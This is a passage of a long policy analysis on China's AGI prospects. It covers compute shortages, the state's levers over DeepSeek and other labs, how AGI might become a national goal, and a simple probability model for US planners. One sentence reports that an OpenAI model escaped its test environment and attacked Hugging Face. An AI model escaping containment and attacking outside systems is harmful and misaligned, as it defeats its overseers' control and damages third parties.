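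A lab spending state money would pay the same prices. If the AI fund gave DeepSeek its entire 60 billion yuan, DeepSeek could buy about 25,000 B300s, assuming sellers had that many and did not raise their prices again. That is half the number Liang said he would need for one training run on the scale of the largest American models.

Domestic chips cannot quickly replace foreign ones. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. It expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories make more HBM, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times.

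Multiplying the two advantages gives Nvidia's lead in total output, which falls from somewhat over 200 to one in 2026 to about 100 to one in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, Epoch AI says, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's total. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

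These comparisons are with Nvidia's worldwide production, and a single lab does not need all of that. China could in principle give one company a large share of the chips Huawei makes, and Huawei has reportedly already set some aside for DeepSeek. Such an allocation is probably the most useful thing the state could arrange quickly, since officials could put pressure on Huawei and its other customers, many of which are state-owned. But the chips that went to DeepSeek would not be available to the factories, hospitals and telecoms companies that AI+ is supposed to equip.

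### A very large site that is small by American standards

State support can get data centres built quickly in Inner Mongolia, where local governments can supply land and electricity. According to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. The city of Ulanqab now has data centres for some of the country's largest technology companies.

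Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the same region, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and company documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

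Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older model. They divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies more than a million for Colossus 2. A B300 counts as more than two H100s, so if Huawei gave DeepSeek all of Horinger, Liang would still have less than the equivalent of his 50,000 GB300s.

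China can evidently build and power data centres faster than it can fill them with good chips. Epoch AI expects the site's power to double by early 2028, from 170 megawatts to 351, but its computing capacity to grow by only 74%. Its estimated cost also doubles, from $6.4 billion to $13.3 billion.

The peak figures probably also overstate how well the Chinese chips perform in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, although they can train on domestic ones at extra cost. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves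 open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, large-scale training on domestic chips is already possible, though not necessarily cheap or fast.

### The push towards Huawei

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried, but the training runs kept failing even with Huawei's engineers in the office. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips. Fan and Li cite Chinese press reports that Liang, in the leaked meeting, spoke of China's continued reliance on Nvidia for AI development.

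The pressure is reportedly stronger on state-funded data centres. In late 2025 the government told new ones to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters. A lab that accepts space in such a centre therefore gets its state support as Huawei chips, whether or not they suit its research.

Giving labs domestic chips favours applications over AGI, even if nobody intended it to. These chips are good enough to answer customers' questions but weaker for training new models, so a lab that receives more of them can serve many more customers but cannot run many more large experiments. But each customer DeepSeek serves on Huawei hardware frees some Nvidia chips for research. How much this helps a lab's research depends on how many of its Nvidia chips it had been using to serve customers. It could help Alibaba a good deal, since its researchers complained that serving customers took most of their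 compute.

The quickest way for Beijing to speed up AGI research would be to let labs import more foreign chips, which would cost the state nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. The purchase would also have needed Washington's consent, but Beijing chose to limit imports to protect its own chipmakers.

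### Permission to offer a model

Since August 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI service offered to the Chinese public with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion, which covers more or less any chatbot. The company first tests its own model. Under the national standard for AI security, it must check the answers to at least 1,000 sample questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer. A source of training text fails if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. Chongqing took the two binding targets in its AI plan from these thresholds.

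The tests assess what a model says, above all about politics, and not how capable it is, so a system far more capable than any existing one could pass. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a DeepSeek model became good enough to do the work of Liang's researchers, he could use it inside the company without registering it.

Registration matters more to a company that depends on sales. The regulator can delay a product by asking for more tests, and three months is a long delay in a market where models become outdated in about that time. Such a delay would hurt the share prices of MiniMax or Zhipu. DeepSeek would lose some revenue and much publicity, but it could continue its research.

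### Permission to travel and to export

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, out of concern that they might reveal secrets or be detained. There was no formal ban, but those who did go were supposed to report their plans. According to other reports that spring, some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports.

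Travel limits keep knowledge and people in China, which a government might want whether it valued AI for industry or for AGI. They can also harm research, because several Chinese labs depend on people who studied or worked in America, and a researcher at OpenAI who is considering a job in Hangzhou may hesitate if it means giving up foreign conferences. The limits help Liang somewhat, since he badly wants to keep his team and they make it harder for his staff to join a foreign rival, though not a domestic one such as Tencent.

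Officials have reportedly also considered restricting exports of the most advanced models. They could use the government's catalogue of technologies that companies may not sell abroad without a licence. In 2020 they added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. They could easily add frontier models, but the restriction would be hard to apply to open weights, since anybody who has downloaded a model can keep it and pass it on. In practice officials would have to stop labs from publishing the weights.

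A rule against publishing models would hurt DeepSeek and Moonshot more than any other measure discussed here. Both attract researchers, users and free improvements from abroad by publishing their models, and Moonshot has staked its business on doing so. A lab that could not publish would depend more on Chinese customers, many of whom want the practical tools that AI+ promotes. It might also become a closed laboratory that works mainly for the state. Beijing has reason to hesitate because its own policy promotes open source. A rule that applied only to models above some level of capability would be a strong sign that officials had begun to treat capability as a strategic asset.

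### Permission to list

DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). CITIC is state-controlled and invested in the October funding round. 刘 reports that DeepSeek plans to apply at the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027, and that it appointed its first chief financial officer in late September.

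A company that wants to list on the mainland usually has to register a period of coaching by a securities firm before it can apply (杨, 2026, *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO*). The exchange then reviews the application, and the national securities regulator must approve the registration. Officials can stop the process very late, as they did in November 2020 when they halted the listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before its shares were due to trade. A company such as Moonshot cannot avoid the regulator by listing in Hong Kong, because mainland businesses must file with it before they list there.

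Regulators can also make listing easier. In June 2025 they allowed AI companies to use a STAR Market route meant for firms with little or no revenue. This helps labs that have not yet built their main product, and it is one of the few state policies that directly reward waiting for a technology. Once listed, a company must publish regular results, which shareholders compare. MiniMax and Zhipu both lost a large part of their market value after their early investors became free to sell in the summer. Liang would probably keep control of DeepSeek after a listing, but the value of his employees' options would rise and fall with the quarterly results.

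If the state refused to let DeepSeek list, its investors would be hurt first. They have no votes, and a listing is the only way they can sell their stakes within five years. DeepSeek has enough cash to wait, so the threat is less severe for Liang than it was for Zhipu, which was spending far more than it earned before its listing.

### "Not a cent"

In the leaked transcript of the May meeting, Liang says that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent. A month later a national fund bought shares for about 1 billion yuan, and by the end of October state investors had contributed nearly 30 billion. Liang was wrong if he meant state money of any kind. If he meant grants and subsidies, the two rounds do not contradict him, because the state investors paid the same valuation as everyone else and expect a return. He was also speaking to potential investors, who would have been less willing to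 accept his terms if they had thought the state would pay for everything.

The remark is a poor guide to the state's power over DeepSeek, because the state can use most of that power without spending money. Officials can refuse a registration, keep a passport or delay an application to list shares. Liang's voting rights let him ignore the AI fund's 0.39% stake at a shareholders' meeting, but they do not protect him from these measures, so he would be unwise to ignore the internet regulator.

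The same powers are much less useful for pushing DeepSeek towards AGI. Within a day, officials could stop it from publishing its next model, but to help it train a much larger one, they would have to find tens of thousands of scarce advanced chips. They also cannot get continual learning solved by ordering researchers to solve it, and could help most by not interfering with their work.

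## How a company's goal could become a national one

Chinese officials would have to want AGI themselves before they could mobilise the country's chips and researchers behind it. Usually, someone with access to the leadership proposes a new national goal, the Politburo or Xi endorses it, and the State Council writes a plan and puts a ministry in charge. Budgets and targets then go down to the provinces. So far, AGI has appeared in one sentence from the Politburo, in 2023, and one clause of a Five-Year Plan. Several groups could push it further through this process.

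| Who makes the case | Whom they have to persuade | What might persuade them | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder | The premier and the officials who draft his policies | A model that beats the best American ones | Labs get more chips and a say in national plans |
| A city or province | The planning ministry | A local AGI policy that produces successful companies | Other provinces copy it, with national targets |
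| Scientists who advise the state | The Politburo and the ministries that fund research | Agreement among trusted experts on a path to AGI | AGI gets its own research programme |
| A ministry in need of a role | The State Council | A plan that ties AGI to existing programmes | The ministry gets an AGI office, staff and a budget |
| Military and security officials | Xi | Signs that AI is giving the United States a decisive advantage | An emergency programme, much of it secret |

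These efforts can reinforce one another, as several of them did before the State Council's AI plan of 2017.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the standard example of a lab's achievement changing Chinese policy. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017. The State Council published its AI plan on 20 July 2017, less than two months after Ke's defeat, as an essay published by Asia Society points out. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

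The testimony behind this story is thin. Ding took the professors' remark from a New York Times article, which Quartz also summarised. The newspaper did not name the professors, and they claimed only that the Go defeats had played a role.

Ke's defeat came too late to have prompted the plan. AI had first appeared in the premier's annual work report that March, and the science minister, Wan Gang, had already announced that a national AI plan was coming, according to a brief from the Wilson Center (2017). In February the government had added the "AI 2.0" project to its list of scientific megaprojects.

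Lee's defeat the year before is a more plausible cause, though most officials reacted slowly. The 15 megaprojects the government announced in July 2016, four months after the match, did not include AI. Some military planners reacted faster. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) cites a publication from the Central Military Commission's joint command centre, which argued within months of the match that AlphaGo had demonstrated AI's potential for commanding forces. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that China's internet giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets.

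Scientists and bureaucrats did much of the persuading. The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed AI 2.0, and one of its members, Pan Yunhe, set out the argument for it. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) mentions AlphaGo as one example among many, along with search engines, smart cities and industrial robots. Pan thought AI advances mainly when society has a use for it, and that machines were unlikely to surpass people's general intelligence within 60 years. In November 2017 he became head of the 27-member committee that advises on the plan, according to CSET.

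The science ministry also had something to gain. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, describe it as a declining ministry that tied AI to almost all its other science programmes. They judged the plan "not a moonshot" because it had many aims, whereas the moon landing had one.

AlphaGo probably helped people who already wanted an AI plan to get a bigger one sooner, but the Chinese state did not adopt DeepMind's goal. DeepMind was aiming at AGI when it built AlphaGo, whereas the State Council chose industrial growth, better public services and military uses, and mentioned AGI only in passing as a research topic.

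### DeepSeek's first months in favour

DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 looks like a repeat of this story with a Chinese lab, and the dates are easier to establish.

- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, at about noon. According to Geopolitechs, Liang Wenfeng then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, to attend a symposium with Premier Li Qiang.
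- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 18%, a figure given by Asia Society (2025). DeepSeek's app had by then reached the top of the iPhone charts in both China and the United States.
- 17 February: Liang attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs.
- 5 March: Li Qiang delivered the government's annual work report, which again promoted AI+.
- 25 April: Xi led the Politburo's study session on AI.

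Li's office must have invited Liang before anyone outside DeepSeek could use R1, and a week before the stock market reacted, so the worldwide excitement about R1 cannot explain the invitation. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, is a better explanation, since it had come out in December and impressed developers. Or officials may simply have wanted someone from the industry.

The guest list supports that simpler explanation. Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The others included executives from two state banks, the party secretary of Zhejiang University, a robotics expert and a world-champion gymnast. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) explains that the symposium was part of revising the work report. Premiers consult a cross-section of society at such events, so an invitation does not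 mean that the government shares a guest's ambitions.

The order of events also fits with Liang having timed the release for the meeting. Moonshot may have done something similar in July 2026, when it launched Kimi K3 just before Xi's speech in Shanghai. DigiChina describes that launch as "seemingly coordinated". If labs schedule releases around political events, they are seeking officials' attention rather than following orders.

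R1 was famous by the time of Xi's meeting in February, which probably helped Liang get a seat. But the meeting was mainly about business confidence, which China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* says was damaged by the crackdowns of 2021. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Xi also wanted private companies to invest more and to lead in fields such as chips, AI, new energy and robotics. Six executives spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, Will Semiconductor, Unitree and Xiaomi. Liang attended, but Fortune (2025) does not list him among the speakers.

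The policies that followed gave DeepSeek's industry more attention but did not adopt its goal of AGI. Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the team that drafted the work report, said the priorities for 2025 were AI adoption in factories, farms and services; specialised models; and AI-powered devices, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. In DigiChina's forum on the April study session, Kristy Loke observed that the government was improving access to compute and data nationwide instead of putting key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions".

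A second founder got the same kind of access a year later. On 19 January 2026, Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at Li Qiang's symposium, where guests discussed the draft Five-Year Plan and the work report, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. Two months later, the plan included its clause on exploring AGI. Yan talks about AGI, which he considers inherently multimodal. But the planners already had a draft when he arrived, and it is unclear from public accounts whether that draft contained the clause. The premier's remarks, as reported in Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*, were about domestic demand, consumption and innovation in general.

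### From the centre to the provinces, and back?

Chinese governments often try out a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. With AGI, national leaders at first influenced local governments instead. In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to AGI, and Beijing's city government issued its AGI measures the next month. Guangdong and Anhui also published guidelines for building AGI. *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence*, by Tao, Han and colleagues, attributes those guidelines to the Politburo's instruction.

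For a local trial to change national policy, planners need a result they can see and copy. Local leaders have little reason to produce one for AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes by four analysts on events around the Shanghai conference, lists what regional leaders are assessed on: jobs, growth in businesses and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. An AGI lab with a few hundred researchers employs few people by a Chinese city's standards, while a robot factory could help with most of these goals. A mayor who wants to attract companies can therefore put "AGI" in the title of a policy and spend the money on computing centres and robots, which is roughly what Beijing and Chongqing have done.

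The local policies probably helped keep the term in official use between 2023 and 2026. It is doubtful that they shaped the national clause, because national leaders had already used the term and the planners did not need a city to suggest it. Similar phrases in local and national documents would not prove local influence, since the same scientists advise both levels of government. An early draft or an official's account of where the clause came from would be better evidence.

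Graylin writes that companies often consider access to city and provincial leaders the most valuable local support they get, ahead of office space or computing power. A provincial party secretary can take a founder's argument to Beijing, and some secretaries later move to senior posts there.

DeepSeek made little use of this route. It was apparently absent when Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, held a technology symposium with local companies in February 2025. Trivium China (2025) suggested that DeepSeek needed advanced chips and may have thought the province could do little to help. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Zhejiang officials nonetheless screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters to stop trying to recruit its staff.

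### The scientists in between

Chinese leaders regularly ask scientists to lecture them. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the national legislature's standing committee on AI. The lecture is available in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI in 2025. Qian reports that a few months later Zheng told China's main AI conference that AI systems should pursue goals, learn from the results and keep improving their own behaviour.

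Zhu Song-Chun has asked for more than any of them. In March 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed giving AGI the same strategic importance as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. The Politburo's sentence on AGI came the following month. Zhu may have influenced it, but ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, would have been enough to get the leaders' attention. They did not create the kind of programme he had asked for.

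Qian sees traces of the scientists' ideas in the wording of the 2026 plan. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 that the way to AGI was to fuse generalist and specialist AI. The plan calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel. The two ideas are similar, but someone who only wanted better factory software would also ask for both kinds of model.

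Scientists who want officials to listen also have to use the state's vocabulary. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who gives speeches on AGI, wrote about AI+ in *People's Daily* in August 2025 with Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the planning ministry. Zhang and Huo (2025) open with Xi's call for self-reliance and an "application orientation". Qian finds academics doing the same in reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing and public data. This brings AGI to officials' attention, but those who read about it only as a manufacturing tool may reasonably conclude that they need better manufacturing tools rather than AGI.

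The advisers also disagree. Gong Ke, who heads a state institute on AI strategy, thinks it is more important for China to bring AI to everyone than to pursue AGI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, expects large models to remain the foundation for everything else, while Zhou sees robots as the last stage. A minister who wanted to fund work towards AGI would therefore get conflicting advice on how to reach it.

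Advisers and companies have more clearly succeeded in getting rules relaxed. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output. Carnegie calls this effectively impossible. Scholars discussed the draft and published specific amendments, while companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. The government was worried about growth at the time, so it had reason to listen. It was also much easier to persuade it to drop a harmful rule than to pay for AGI.

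Johanna Costigan's reading of the April 2025 study session fits this record. She thinks policymakers would tacitly support AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Officials who already promote AI+ could accept that goal without changing their views much.

### Pressure from the United States

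A foreign threat could make AGI a national goal faster than lectures by scientists could. Chinese officials follow American debates closely. CNAS described in 2019 how government bodies routinely translated and circulated US reports on AI, so officials have presumably noticed American politicians and executives talking about a race to AGI. By April 2025, Paul Triolo thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States wanted to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. He interpreted Xi's demand for independence in chips and basic software as a direct response to that perceived threat.

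If Triolo is right, the threat has already had a large effect on chip policy, which leaders can pursue without deciding whether they believe American talk of AGI.

In the summer of 2026 they had more to worry about. Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good AI had become at hacking, and an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Yet when Graylin asked people at the Shanghai events in July what China wanted from the United States, they most often mentioned removing companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and offered joint investments. Several supported an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the nuclear inspection agency, though many doubted that Washington would keep an agreement.

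When Americans warned about safety, people at the labs replied that if the United States really cared about it, it would let Chinese labs have more compute. They argued that labs short of chips test less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving, since a lab could just as easily use extra chips to train a bigger model, but it shows that they considered the chip shortage the urgent problem.

These conversations are weak evidence about China's security services, whose staff rarely discuss their views with visiting Americans. But public statements fit the same pattern. Loke reads Xi's emphasis on openness in July as an implicit rejection of an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides the outcome. A country several months behind has an obvious reason to take this view, and might drop it if its own labs took the lead.

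The graver warnings have not led to a call for restraint either. The November warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion came without a proposal to slow down. Graylin's contacts thought proposals about losing control of AI were unlikely to get far with Chinese regulators, but proposals to cooperate against criminals and terrorists might. Triolo, at the same conference, found Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. According to CNAS, Chinese officials were worried about an AI arms race in 2018, but most of the leadership regarded more military AI as inevitable and pursued it aggressively.

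Beijing could still suddenly change its mind about AGI. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who worries that the later China becomes convinced of AGI, the more it will have to do to catch up, and that this could be dangerous. Qian expects that even then Beijing would not rush to build American-style self-improving software. The state might adopt the goal of AGI but want Liang to work on robots.

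### How the state could change the lab instead

The state can also influence labs, and there is more evidence that this happens. This can matter even if a lab keeps its goal, because it has a limited number of good engineers, and they can't work on AGI while they are building the applications the state asks for.

In the mildest version, the state uses the lab as a supplier to AI+. After R1 came out, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Carnegie mentions doctors using them for treatment plans and officials using them to look for missing people. Tao and colleagues report that dozens of companies launched "all-in-one" machines that run DeepSeek on chips from Huawei, Hygon, Cambricon and others. This required little of DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models and other companies installed them. If ministries began to expect guaranteed service,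 special versions or help with faults, DeepSeek would need the sales and support staff that Liang has avoided hiring.

Work on domestic chips uses more of a lab's resources. Software written for Nvidia chips runs badly or not at all on Huawei's until engineers rewrite it, and the people who can do this are often those who make research experiments run faster. Graylin counts their time as part of the burden of China's chip shortage. At the Shanghai exhibition, Triolo saw many chipmakers advertise hardware as "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba or MiniMax. A lab could spend a year making each new chip useful, as national policy requires, and get no closer to continual learning. The work might still prove useful later if Nvidia's chips became unavailable.

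The harsher precedent is the campaign against internet companies that began in 2020. Regulators halted Ant's share listing that November. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies. The government also wiped out most of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

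Carnegie places this campaign in a longer cycle. From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders thought the country was behind in AI and regulated it lightly. As they became more confident, partly because Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, they tightened control. In late 2022, ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. The economy was also doing badly, and the leaders loosened the rules again. DeepSeek restored their confidence in 2025, but the economy stayed weak, so Carnegie could not predict which way policy would go.

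Confidence in Chinese technology fits this history better than economic growth does. The economy grew about 6.5% a year in the first period, when regulation was light. It grew only 2.3% in 2020, when the crackdown began, although it was recovering by the autumn. Four periods are too few to prove a pattern, and the crackdown had other causes, including Xi's campaign against inequality and the party's centenary in 2021.

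Events in 2026 have so far fit the idea that officials regulate AI more strictly when they are confident in China's progress. In July, with Kimi K3 close to the frontier, Xi called for new AI laws, systems to monitor risks and plans for emergencies. Kendra Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Chinese labs have since lost ground to American ones. If the idea is right, officials should now become more lenient, and the rules they issue in 2027 will show whether they have.

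The state seems less likely to launch a full crackdown on AGI labs than it was to launch one on internet firms. Those companies had huge profits and decided what hundreds of millions of people read every day. DeepSeek has neither huge profits nor much interest in consumers. Carnegie points out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer does not spread the way a social media post can. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have more to fear because they have mass audiences.

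### Signs of state mobilisation

The 2017 plan shows how quickly the Chinese state can organise itself around a goal it has adopted. The State Council issued the plan in July. By September it had set up an implementation office under the science ministry with 15 other agencies, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, and the committee of experts followed in November. These steps didn't guarantee success, but they let outsiders see who was responsible. The following signs would suggest that the state had adopted AGI as a goal in the same way.

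| Sign | What had appeared publicly by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute pooled for a few labs | Partly: calls for very large clusters and reports that Huawei had set chips aside for DeepSeek, but no national allocation for AGI research |
| A dedicated AGI budget | No: state funds had bought shares in labs, and public money had gone to chips and AI in general |
| Forced mergers of labs | No: the number of models had shrunk, but the main labs were still competing |
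| Weights closed on official orders | No: officials had reportedly considered export limits, while labs continued to promote open source |
| A named official or office responsible for AGI | No: the planning ministry coordinated AI+, which does not mention AGI |

The evidence on compute is the hardest to interpret. Triolo expects the government to work with the chipmaker SMIC, Huawei and other designers to allocate the country's most advanced production capacity. That decides whose chips get made, and officials could later use the same arrangement to decide which labs get them. But he expects the first users of Huawei's largest new system to be Huawei, state-run clouds, telecoms operators and other state companies. In the autumn DeepSeek still faced Chinese market prices for Nvidia servers, which would be surprising if it were the centre of a national AGI project.

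Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says its valuation depends on the belief that the state will underwrite its long-term success. The state's stake is small and carries little formal power, but that belief could matter. If DeepSeek ran into trouble after becoming a national symbol, leaders might rescue it to avoid embarrassment, and the state would then own much more of an AGI lab than it had planned.

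Mergers and closed weights can both have commercial causes. The Shanghai exhibition featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later, mostly because weaker developers could not keep up. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. Leaders of Chinese labs described this to Graylin as a business decision, and said in July that the government had not pressured them to close their own models. An order to several competing labs at once would be much better evidence of mobilisation than one company's change of strategy.

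The lack of an office in charge of AGI is better evidence of whether the government is committed to it than the lack of pooled compute. China has few chips to spare, so pooling them would mean taking them from other users, and even a committed government might need years to do that. Naming a responsible official takes very little effort. The State Council did so within about two months in 2017, while the Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI had gone nearly nine months without anyone publicly in charge of it.

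## Whose intent should US planning rest on?

American officials have to decide what to do about chips, lab security and their own AI programmes before anyone knows whether Beijing will put someone in charge of AGI. They can base their plans on what the Chinese state wants, on what the Chinese labs want, or only on what Chinese AI will be able to do.

The argument for watching the state is that only it can command a whole country's chips, power stations and researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that many people in Washington read. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his warning that China would become "a formidable adversary" if the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also judge China by its state, but they see no national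 AGI goal there, so they argue in The Wire China that there is far more scope for cooperation on AI risks than Americans often assume.

The argument for watching the firms is that they train the models and can do so without a national plan. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with OpenAI and Meta among the companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. The September 2026 commentary that criticised analysts for underrating China's AGI ambitions relied on the same idea, citing the quality of two companies' models as its evidence.

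People who plan for capability think that good enough models could hurt or help the United States regardless of who wanted them built. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that whether Chinese companies keep making near-frontier models depends on how many chips they can get. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology in Biden's White House, made the same argument to the Senate for Anthropic that December. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Naming only the party is a mistake, since private labs would use many of those chips, but it does little harm to an argument about capability because the chips would help either the labs or the party.

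### A small model of the problem

A little arithmetic shows when the choice between these answers matters. Let *s* be the chance that the Chinese state mobilises for AGI, which means making it a funded, staffed and supervised national goal. Let *a* be the chance that China reaches AGI-level systems by a given date if the state mobilises, and *b* the chance that it does so without mobilisation. The total chance *P* is then

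*P* = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

If, for illustration, *s* is 0.2, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, mobilisation contributes 0.10 and the labs on their own contribute 0.16, for a total of 0.26. More than 60% of the danger, or of the benefit, would then come from the case in which the state never makes AGI its goal.

The formula can also be written as *P* = *b* + *s*·(*a* − *b*), so state intent matters only to the extent that *a* exceeds *b*. If a mobilised state could do no more for the labs than they can do for themselves, *a* would equal *b*, *s* would drop out, and forecasting Chinese AGI would not require studying Politburo readouts.

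| Case (all numbers illustrative) | *s* | *a* | *b* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Mobilisation is twice as likely | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Money cannot fix the chip shortage | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Money cannot fix the shortage, and mobilisation is certain | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Labs are half as likely to keep pursuing AGI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
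| The state gets in the labs' way when it mobilises | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The chip shortage narrows the gap between *a* and *b* more than anything else does. A mobilised state could pay for far more chips than DeepSeek can, but it would buy them in the same small and expensive market. Forecasts disagree on whether domestic supply will rise or fall relative to Nvidia's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total computing capacity falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, while Epoch AI expects a smaller share that slowly rises. Under either forecast, a Chinese AGI programme would be very short of domestic chips.

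Some of the gap remains, because officials could still assign Huawei's best chips to one lab or allow more Nvidia chips to be imported. Those imports also need Washington's consent, so the United States partly controls how much difference Chinese mobilisation would make.

The firms' intent enters the model through *b*, which is the chance that the labs keep trying to build AGI multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they do. If those chances are 80% and 25%, *b* is 0.2. If shareholders or customers draw the labs towards ordinary products, so that the chance of their trying falls to 40%, *b* falls to 0.1. On these numbers, that fall would lower the total by 0.08, which is slightly more than doubling *s* would raise it. An analyst who follows Beijing closely but ignores evidence of the labs' intent, such as DeepSeek's hiring, could therefore miss a change that matters about as much as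 a doubling of *s*.

The model does not account for harm, and the state may matter more once harm is considered. If an AGI built under state direction would be three times as dangerous to the United States as one built by a private lab, multiplying the 0.10 by three would raise mobilisation's share of the expected harm from less than 40% to about 65%. However, Beijing could leave the labs alone until one succeeded and then take over its system. Americans waiting for signs of mobilisation would then get very little warning.

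### Six decisions that need different evidence

A planner does not need one answer for everything, because US policies differ in what they assume about China.

| US choice | Whose intent it depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Mostly nobody's | Any lab or government agency can use the chips |
| Security at US labs | Nobody's | Stolen model weights are useful for almost any purpose |
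| Action against distillation | The firms' | Labs choose how to train their models |
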